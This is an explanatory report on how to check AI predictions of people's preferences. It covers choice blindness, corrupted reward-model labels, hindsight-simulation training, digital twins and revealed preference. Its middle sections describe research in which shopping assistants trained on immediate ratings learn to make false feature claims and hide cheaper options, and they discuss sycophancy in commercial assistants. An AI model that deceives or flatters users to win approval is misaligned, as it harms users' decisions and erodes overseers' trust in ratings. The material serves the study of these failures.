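# Checking an AI's predictions of what people want without relying on introspection

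## How a wrong prediction of someone's preferences can go unnoticed

Many AI systems act on a guess about what someone wants. A streaming service picks the next film, and an email assistant chooses the reply its user would be likely to send. A *preference prediction* is an AI system's estimate, explicit or implied by its behaviour, of what a particular person wants or would choose. A *misprediction* is a preference prediction that is wrong about that person. Developers mostly look for mispredictions by asking people. They collect thumbs-up clicks and star ratings, or show people two answers and ask which is better, and use the results to train and test systems. This method depends on people noticing when a system has got them wrong, and they often do not.

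Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using software that groups conversations and summarises each group so that researchers don't have to read users' messages. In one recurring pattern, people asked Claude to write personal messages, many of them to romantic partners. Claude wrote the complete text, and the users accepted it more or less word for word, with remarks like "perfect" and "I'll send this". In about 50 conversations, users who had sent such a message to a partner, a relative or an ex came back and said they regretted it. They wrote things like "It wasn't me", or said they should have listened to their own intuition.

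A draft of this kind is a prediction of what the user would want to say to that person. The user approved it when sending it, but later said it was wrong. The evidence is limited because the approving and regretful remarks come from separate groups of conversations. Many of the regretted messages had also ended in a rejection or a fight, so part of the regret may be about the reply. The data include regret only when a user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they leave out anyone whose friendship weakened after a drafted message but who never connected the two.

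An *immediate rating* is a person's judgement of an AI's output given straight after the interaction, before anyone can know its consequences. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations in which Claude risked taking over a user's value-laden decisions. The share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. But it was still above average when users had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, presumably because most of them still held the belief.

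### Approval as evidence about an AI's aims

An *overseer* is a person on whose judgements developers rely to train, evaluate or direct an AI system. Take two systems with the same overseer. One tries to give her what she wants, and the other tries to get her approval, for whatever further reason. If both can model her well, both will produce work she approves of, and her approval hardly helps to tell them apart. In the language of probability, the support her approval lends to the idea that a system shares her aims depends on the ratio

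P(approval | the system aims at what she wants) / P(approval | the system aims at her approval),

and the better both systems predict her, the closer that ratio comes to 1.

A system's mistakes can help a user tell whether it is seeking her approval or simply doesn't know her tastes. Errors that consistently favor whatever pleases her on a first reading suggest that it is seeking approval, while errors in all directions are more likely to come from ignorance. But someone has to find the mistakes first, and her approval is a poor way to find them because an approval-seeking system is good at winning it.

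There is no answer key for people's preferences, but questions with a right answer give an idea of how people fare without an outside check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss physics, probability and logic puzzles with an AI adviser that had been either right or wrong in every earlier conversation. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they did not see it, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

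Asking people whether a prediction fits them does not help much either. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports that participants found fictitious AI predictions about their own behaviour convincing, and more convincing than fictitious astrological ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that people choosing between two AI agents picked the one that predicted them better at a rate not reliably above chance. A prediction can also come true by changing the person. In the two experiments behind *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 participants wrote about social questions, and those who saw slanted autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American reports that they tended not to notice the slant or the shift, and that warning them made no difference.

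### What people can report about their own choices

People can learn less about their own minds through introspection than it seems. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes, the ones that lead from a stimulus to a judgement or a choice. Sometimes people did not know what had influenced them, did not know that they had responded, or knew both but did not see the link. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they name a plausible cause for such a choice rather than observing the process that produced it.

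In the best-known demonstration, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

How much this proves is still in dispute. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. Either way, knowing what one prefers is different from knowing what caused the preference. A shopper can know that she likes the pair on the right without knowing that its place on the table made her like it.

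People's mistakes about why they chose something still matter when designers build a system from their explanations. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to make a total of 750 choices between two emails they might have an AI draft, and then to rank the factors that had mattered. These rankings are *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they want in a survey, a rating criterion or an instruction. Participants ranked urgency first, but it had no correlation with their choices, while the effort of composing the reply had a correlation of 0.60. A rule that weighted the four factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted them equally and 61.3% for one that weighted them by behaviour. Using the self-reports was therefore slightly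 less accurate than ignoring them. However, the margins are thin, and participants ranked effort only slightly below urgency on average (2.18 against 2.06), so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a "complete preference inversion". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a related gap between the priorities people state and the concrete features that raise their ratings.

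Choice blindness is more troubling, because it concerns the choice itself. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly switched the faces, showed participants the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught only 13% of the switches at the time, and on the rest they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The British Psychological Society noted in its digest of the experiment that these reasons were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for real choices, and that later interviews provided evidence against the idea that participants had noticed and kept quiet. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented the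 method as the experimental programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had never received.

### Choice blindness in the training of AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI assistants, relies on choices much like these. Annotators compare two AI answers and pick the better one. Developers use those picks to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for choice blindness and its consequences at three points in this process.

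Wu first tested 50 annotators, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who each judged 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a written justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants caught none.

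One pair of answers was about Lucifer's title "morning star". The participant chose the one about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then displayed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu also sorted the justifications by the answer their content came from. In 42 cases (21%), the reasons drew on the swapped-in answer, so the participant was defending a choice they had never made. In 69 (34.5%), they drew on the answer the participant had really picked, and in 71 (35.5%) they were too vague to place, such as "Good response. I like it". This breakdown makes the headline figure less striking, because in more than a third of the trials participants kept some memory of their original choice even though they didn't object to the swap. The coding was also strict. A swap counted as detected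 only if the participant expressly said that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked, so merely criticising it counted as a miss. Nine participants who caught nothing during the task were able to describe the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

The swap came after the click, so the click recorded the participant's real choice, and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored it. The 91% figure therefore shows how little protection a second look by the annotator gives, not how often training labels are wrong. This holds at least when the page shows only one of the two answers. Professional platforms often keep both in view, and annotators there might do better.

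Developers who distrust human annotators can have AI models compare answers instead, and Wu tested fifteen such models. After a model had picked an answer and given its reasons, the next message credited it with the opposite choice, without pressuring it. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. However, all of them could reread their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six still rejected the false attribution almost every time. Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the message credited a model with its real choice but called the other answer much better and urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. (That figure covers thirteen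 models because a coding error affected the other two.) The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

For the remaining experiment Wu put wrong preferences into the training data on purpose. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

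where r is the reward model's score. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Wu flipped the labels on 10% to 50% of about 160,000 training pairs, trained two reward models of very different sizes on the results, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the labels left alone. Pairwise accuracy, the standard test, is the share of pairs in which the answer that annotators preferred gets the higher score. The mean margin also reflects how much higher. It fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model, and when 33% were wrong in the larger. Accuracy hardly moved. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, by 2.5 points with 20% and by 4.5 points with 30%.

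Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, between the scores of A and B. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the margin falls to about 1.05. That is less than half the original margin, but A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

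Wu's further results suggest that a smaller margin can do harm even when it points in the right direction. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, then graded the picks with the reward model trained on clean labels. The gain from picking shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%. Yet every corrupted reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores when it had more candidates to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Errors also did more damage when they were not random. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. People are probably least sure what they prefer when the choice is close. Statistical tests can expose the corruption,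 but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers ordinarily have neither.

### Scoring a prediction against a reference measure

To tell whether a prediction is right or wrong, a researcher has to compare it with a *reference measure*, often called the ground truth. This is usually another answer from the same person.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put more than 500 questions to 2,058 Americans and built a "digital twin" of each, a language model that receives the person's answers to some questions and predicts the answers to others. On a question with two options, accuracy is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. On a numerical scale it is

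accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − predicted answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. The twins averaged 71.7% over 17 tasks.

People don't answer perfectly consistently, so it would be unfair to expect predictions of their answers to be 100% accurate. When Toubia and colleagues repeated the test questions at least two weeks later, participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. This rate, called the *test-retest ceiling*, is the benchmark for predictions of those answers. The predictions were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the benchmark (71.7 / 81.7).

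The twins' score of 71.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing already scores 59.2% on these tasks, because a guess on a scale is seldom as far off as it could be. The participants' own consistency was 81.7%, so the twins covered about 56% of the distance between guessing and that level. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people from the same sample and their twins. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's averaged about 0.20. A twin can score well by predicting what people of a certain age and politics tend to answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce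 average effects while carrying little information about which individuals depart from the average. Those departures matter here because a misprediction concerns one person.

A model can predict a person's choices more accurately than her own earlier answers do. Someone who picks her usual option 80% of the time, and the other one at random moments, will agree with her own earlier answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts the usual option will be right 80% of the time. People are also least consistent when the choice is hardest. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to an identical case 6% to 20% of the time, most often when the case involved many trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues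 ask whether an AI should then match the earlier answer, the later one or neither, which repeating the question cannot settle alone.

There is a deeper difficulty, which is that agreement between two answers shows only that they are stable. Write a person's answers on two occasions as

y₁ = w + b + e₁ and y₂ = w + b + e₂,

where w is what the person wants, b is an error that recurs whenever someone asks the question in this way, and e is passing noise. Subtract one answer from the other and both w and b drop out. The retest therefore picks up the noise and misses the recurring error. A model that has learned w + b can reach the benchmark or beat it. A model that had somehow learned w alone would lose marks in proportion to b.

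Most of the test questions in Twin-2K-500 replicate classic experiments on biased judgement, and participants saw the same version both times. In one, people estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low figure, which pulls their estimates towards it. The correct number, 54, was given by 98.8% of the twins, who lost marks wherever the figure had misled the participant they were imitating. In a guessing game with one best strategy, the twins always played it, while about 30% of participants did. A twin that shared its participant's bias would have scored higher on both tasks.

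It is harder to tell who is wrong about a preference. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a flu that kills 10% of people who catch it, compared with only 4% of their AI twins. The participants may have had a bias against harm caused by acting, a considered objection to it, or less trust in medicine than the model's answers reflected. Asking them the same question a third time would not show which explanation is correct.

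### Three other reference measures

Researchers can use three standards of truth other than what people say they want. The first is a *hindsight rating*, a judgement the person gives after seeing what the AI's output led to, or a simulation of it. (A *delayed re-rating*, which repeats the question after some time with no new information about the outcome, tests only whether the judgement lasts.) The second is *revealed preference*, a preference inferred from what a person chooses, and in particular from an *incentivized choice*, whose result the person actually receives. Ellis and Huang, for example, scored their AI agents against choices between lotteries that could pay out real money. The third is a *long-run outcome*, a measured result in the person's life or work weeks or more after the AI's advice or action. A rival view is that researchers should keep self-reports as the reference measure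 and improve them.

These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A user who sent Claude's draft to an ex and wrote the next day that "it wasn't me" has rejected the prediction in hindsight. But the user also chose to send the message when the stakes were real, and by that standard the prediction was correct. How the two people are getting on a year later might support either conclusion.

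## The case for rating advice after its outcome is known

Advice is usually good or bad because of what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates a travel plan before the trip, or a drafted message before the reply, has to guess how things will go, so the accuracy of the rating depends on the guess. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button makes the same kind of guess, usually without noticing. Some researchers ask for it explicitly. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), raters ranked answers to people seeking advice on their well-being, and one instruction was to "imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months".

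*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to argue against immediate ratings. Poor forecasting alone would only make ratings noisy, but people also make their forecasts while reading the AI's output, which is a bigger problem. An AI can therefore earn a higher rating by giving advice that will turn out better, or by making the person more optimistic about advice that won't. Training on immediate ratings rewards both. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises for it. Liang and colleagues expect the assistant to create a "positive illusion" by inventing or exaggerating good points and leaving out bad ones. The user is satisfied at first, then makes a worse decision than honest advice would have led to. This can happen even if the user sees everything the AI did, because the deception concerns the future.

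Liang and colleagues propose asking people to rate advice after they have seen its outcome. Someone who has unpacked a television can see its resolution and doesn't need to predict it. Her rating no longer has to depend on what the AI led her to expect, although that may still influence her judgement, as may the mere fact that things went well or badly. Developers can't easily make thousands of people live with bad advice before rating it, so the method simulates the consequences. A language model simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

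### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a conversation ends at time k and the user then acts for N more steps, long enough for the consequences to arrive. Her utility over this acting phase is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, and θ represents her preferences, which the AI does not know at first. The function r measures how good that state and action are for someone with those preferences. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

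At the end of the conversation the user is in some internal state z, which includes her beliefs and perhaps her mood. The world is in a state s, which includes facts she can't see, such as the resolution of a television in a warehouse. Her expected utility from that point is EU(s, z; θ). It depends on z because her beliefs and mood affect how she acts, and on s because the facts affect what her actions lead to. To turn this into a value for the conversation, someone has to supply probabilities for s:

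foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

In the foresight value, b is the user's own belief about the world. It depends on z, and therefore on everything the AI has told her. In the hindsight value, P is the belief of a *world model*, a system that simulates what happens next, and w is its internal state. Developers can keep w independent of what the AI told the user. If the world model is a language model, they do this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

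The user's state z appears in both formulas, as it should. If the AI has persuaded her that a television has 8K resolution, she will act on that belief, and the hindsight value must include the cost of the purchase. The two formulas differ only in whose beliefs are used to estimate how the purchase is likely to turn out.

The world model can be wrong. If it underestimates how often cheap dishwashers break, advice to buy them will look better than it is, and training will push the assistant towards that advice. But nothing the assistant tells the user can make the world model more optimistic, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her about the dishwasher. Liang and colleagues therefore hold that the method works even when the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own world model.

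They also prove a result about how much hindsight a rater needs. It assumes that rewards lie between fixed bounds, r_min and r_max, and that the rater sees what happened up to N steps after the conversation. It also assumes that she is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards in place of scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B) + e)), with |e| ≤ γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

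R is the total discounted reward, including rewards that arrive after she stops watching, and β measures how sensitive she is to differences in it. The error e shrinks as N grows. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, e can be as large as 18 with no hindsight, 6.3 after ten steps and 0.09 after fifty. With enough hindsight, her choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen every consequence.

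This theorem gives the argument limited support. The proof only bounds the rewards that arrive after the rater stops watching, and it doesn't involve the AI's influence on her. Liang and colleagues treat an immediate rating as the case N = 0, where the rater ignores the future. Their informal argument, however, is that she forecasts the future and the AI distorts her forecast. The theorem also assumes that she sees what really happened and judges it by her true preferences. The case for simulated outcomes therefore depends on the experiments and on keeping the world model independent of the conversation.

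### A buyer who needs 8K resolution

Most of the experiments take place in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, at the lowest price, and has three options to choose from. A chatbot can see a table of each product's features, and the customer can't. Liang and colleagues score the customer's decision by a simple rule:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature;
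- otherwise, U = lowest price of any option with the feature / price paid.

In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Option A had it for $1,860, and option C had it for $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not listed. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

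Suppose that B turns out to lack 8K. Then C scores 1,438 / 1,438 = 1, A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77, leaving the shop scores 0, and B scores −1. But when the conversation ends, the customer who chose B believes she has found the cheapest television that meets her requirement, which would score 1,010 / 1,010 = 1. An immediate rating draws on that belief, but if she rates the advice after learning the resolution, she can take into account that B lacks 8K.

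The incentive to lie is clearest when no product qualifies. In another test, none of the three televisions had 8K, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. A customer who believes this and buys the cheaper of the two expects a utility of 1 and gets −1, while a customer who hears the truth leaves with 0. The lie therefore looks better than the truth until the customer learns the outcome.

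A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings would still learn to recommend some gambles. Let p be the probability that option B has 8K. Buying B is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Buying C is worth 1 if B lacks 8K but only 1,010 / 1,438, or 0.70, if B has it, because the customer could have paid less. That averages 1 − 0.3p, so B is the better recommendation only when p is above about 0.87. Ratings given after the outcomes of many such purchases would push a chatbot towards that threshold, whereas a customer who has been told that B definitely has 8K will rate the advice as though p were 1.

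### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes. The simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy from each, and chose the store whose service it preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three settings, which were the shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In the immediate condition, the customer compared the stores right after the conversations. In the other two conditions it first learned about the outcome, receiving either limited information, such as whether its purchase met the requirement (*partial hindsight*), or the full information (*oracle hindsight*).

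After training on immediate feedback with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Llama-2-7B earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, far below the 0 they would have got by leaving without buying anything. Partial hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately than the larger model, utility still reached 0.12. This supports the claim that a rough simulator is good enough to remove the incentive to mislead, at least in a setting this simple. Both utilities are still low, since a perfect purchase earns 1.

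Partial hindsight can also miss false claims about the options a customer didn't choose. In another of the dialogues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A, at $950, and B, at $770, both had them. The assistant trained with partial hindsight said that only A did, and the customer bought it. That purchase scores 770 / 950, or 0.81, but hindsight about A alone doesn't disappoint the customer, because A does have adjustable racks. The customer never learns that B would have met the same need for $180 less. Oracle hindsight would reveal this, but in practice people seldom find out about the options they didn't take.

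*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same trained models, examined what the assistant told customers about the cheapest item on the list. When the table did not specify the feature that the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had it 20.9% of the time before training on immediate satisfaction and 84.5% of the time afterwards. When the table showed that the item lacked the feature, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate questions about the model's beliefs suggested that it had become less inclined to report the facts, but not much more confused about them. After the training, each misleading statement that was literally true was also associated with a larger loss in the customer's utility, 0.89 compared with 0.49 before. These results make the proposed mechanism more credible, though they come from the same team, shop and models.

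The strength of the effect in commercial assistants is less clear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because its answers had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed something similar, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It published no measurements with this diagnosis. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues points to a weaker effect. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, for example by deciding for them, and had a reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement, so it did not correct the problem, but it also did not cause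 anything like the collapse in the simulated shop. One likely reason is that a reward model trained for honesty rewards pleasing falsehoods less than a customer's satisfaction does.

### A study with 200 people

Since a language model had supplied the ratings for training, Liang and colleagues also tested the finished assistants on 200 people recruited through Prolific, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and ten used a version trained on partial hindsight. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and were assigned a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and it gave replies generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement, while the others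 learned nothing new. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

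A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants and might have released the worse one. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. Among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among users of the other assistant. Both groups answered the same question about the same products, so the value of an immediate rating seems to depend partly on the honesty of the system being rated, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings to find out whether a system is honest.

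The statistical tests treat the 200 people as independent, but each group of ten who shared a scenario and an assistant saw the same products and prewritten replies. This makes the results look more certain than they should, because there were only ten scenarios. However, Liang and colleagues also compared the assistants scenario by scenario, and the hindsight-trained one consistently scored higher on utility and hindsight ratings.

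Liang and colleagues describe the second rating as a measure of long-term satisfaction, but the whole study took participants a median of 4 minutes and 54 seconds, and none of them bought a television or lived with one. A participant who gave the chatbot a 4 and then read that the product lacked the one feature she needed had an obvious reason to lower her rating. In a separate check of the simulated rater, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B about the better store every time. A simulator that agreed with the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in nine. The comparison also leaves out the people who disagreed with the majority.

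The most important limit is that the researchers assigned participants their requirements. Participants told the chatbot these requirements, and the hindsight information showed whether the purchase met them. The study therefore shows that hindsight can expose a failure to satisfy a known want, but it does not test whether hindsight can reveal a want that the person is unable to report.

The scoring rule makes the same assumption. A customer might ask for 8K because an advertisement impressed her, even though she would be happiest with a cheaper 4K set that fits her living room. If a chatbot sells her that set, the rule gives a utility of −1, however much she enjoys it. Liang and colleagues' "true utility" therefore measures whether the outcome matches a stated preference. That is reasonable for an experiment on deception, where the question is whether the chatbot lied about the resolution.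 To show that hindsight corrects for poor introspection, researchers would have to let people bring their own wants and live with the result, and would need further evidence of what those wants were. Liang and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the same outcome suits one user but not another.

### Simulated and experienced consequences

Someone who rates advice in advance has to guess both what will happen and how much she will like it, and a simulation supplies only the first. If a user reads that her ex replied coldly to the message Claude drafted, she no longer has to predict the reply, but she still has to imagine how she would feel about it. In the formalism, her preferences θ appear in both the foresight value and the hindsight value, on the assumption that she can apply them correctly to any outcome she sees. If she is bad at knowing what she would like, simulating the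 outcome doesn't fix that. Living through the outcome gives her new evidence about what she likes. The users who told Claude that a message they had sent "wasn't me" may only then have recognised a preference they could not have put into words while drafting it.

Simulation does have an advantage besides cost and speed. In real life, each piece of advice produces only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. If the ex had replied warmly, the same message might have caused no regret. A simulator can play out the same decision a hundred times, and the average is a better measure of the advice's quality than a single result.

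But the argument for simulation depends on the simulator being independent of the conversation, which is much harder to achieve outside shopping. A simulator can work out what a buyer gets from her choice and a table of product features, without reading the conversation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to advice on matters such as public policy. A language model projects a chain of events that might follow from an answer, gives each event a likelihood and a severity, and describes how the affected groups would respond. The assistant then revises its answer. On 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, the method improved results by more than 20%. However, the simulator starts from the full text of the answer, and could hardly do otherwise, since the consequences of advice on economic policy depend on what the advice was.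 If the answer understates its risks, the simulator could understate them too. Nobody in this set-up experiences the consequences either, so it tests how well a model predicts them more than how people judge advice once they know the outcome.

Ordinary conversations already contain some real hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method based on users' next messages. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the method has the model reconsider its earlier answer in light of the complaint, and trains it away from the words that now look unlikely. This uses the person's real reaction without requiring anyone to fill in a rating. But most such complaints are about the answer itself, and the data includes what happens after the conversation only if the user comes back and mentions it.

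Even people who suffer the consequences don't always connect them with the advice. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs, and some had apparently acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or ran into legal trouble. Since most of them still held the belief, they would probably have rated the advice favourably later too.

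The closest test using events from people's own lives is small, with eight people taking part for two weeks. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that detects when someone asks a chatbot about one of nine subjects, including shopping, travel, job applications and relationships. The user immediately rates the conversation for qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. When BITE later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it prompts the user to say whether the conversation influenced the decision and whether they would now rate it differently. BITE recorded 182 conversations, and participants reconsidered 71 of them.

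Ratings changed most for trust and relevance, and most of the changes in trust were downward. Participants explained the changes by what they had since checked or looked at again, not by the passage of time. This pattern would be expected if immediate ratings include an overly optimistic forecast, but the evidence is weak. The change in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), and BITE collects ratings of six qualities. If nothing had changed, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The 71 second ratings came from only eight people, and conversations were never rated again if their consequences left no trace in the browser or the inbox.

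Gebreegziabher and colleagues do not treat the later rating as the correct one, and they note that a detected event doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. The event also may not be the outcome that matters. For example, someone who asks a chatbot where to spend the summer and then books a trip will get the second questionnaire when the booking confirmation arrives, before she has seen the place.

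## The case for choices with real stakes

Someone who books a summer trip gives evidence of what she wants without being asked, because she spends money on one place and passes up the others. Economists have long preferred this kind of evidence to what people say they want. In a 1938 article, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observable choices, without assuming anything about how much satisfaction people get from what they buy. Economists call his approach the theory of revealed preference.

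Its basic rule compares what a shopper bought with what she could have bought instead. Suppose she has $10, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. She buys four apples and three pears when she could have bought six apples and two pears for the same money, which reveals that she prefers the first basket. Later the two prices swap. If she now pays $14 for six apples and two pears, when four apples and three pears would have cost only $11, she contradicts her earlier choice. Either her tastes have changed or she doesn't choose consistently. An observer can discover this, and check a prediction about her next basket, without asking her anything.

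This suits the problem of mispredictions because a choice can be genuine even when the person explains it wrongly, as the shoppers did with the stockings. People also don't have to foresee which details will matter. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She never mentioned layovers, perhaps because they didn't occur to her, but her past bookings might have shown that she avoids them.

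### Why economists pay for choices

Picking the better of two AI answers is also a choice, but annotators don't bear the consequences of the answer they pick. Similarly, a survey respondent who says she would pay $30 for a gadget doesn't have to pay it, so she loses nothing if she is wrong. She may forget what else she needs the money for, or want to seem generous. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman criticised experiments with imaginary choices in 1942, and by the end of the 1950s most experimental economists were attaching real payments to theirs, according to *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

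*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both for the same product or service. On average, people said they would pay 21% more than they were willing to pay when the purchase was real. At that rate, someone who would really pay $50 for a lamp says about $60. The gap was wider for expensive products, perhaps because an imaginary purchase doesn't have to fit into a budget. It also seems to be wider for public goods such as environmental protection. Fitzgerald cites meta-analyses that found average overstatements of 35% and 200% for these goods.

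Asking for choices instead of prices doesn't solve the problem. Market researchers often show people several versions of a product, each with its own price, and calculate from their picks what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that when no real purchase followed, this indirect method overstated people's willingness to pay by about 10 percentage points more than asking for a price directly. Many researchers had expected it to be more accurate because it resembles shopping. Choices are therefore not necessarily more trustworthy than statements. The comparisons that developers use to train AI assistants are closer to these hypothetical choices than to real purchases.

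Dividing answers by 1.21 would correct for the average overstatement of 21%, but the average is a poor guide to how much any one person overstates. People may also choose more carelessly when the choices are imaginary. An older review of 31 studies found that in almost all of them, behaviour varied less around the values theory predicts when the stakes were real. Fitzgerald points out that researchers have measured this effect inconsistently, usually without estimating its statistical uncertainty.

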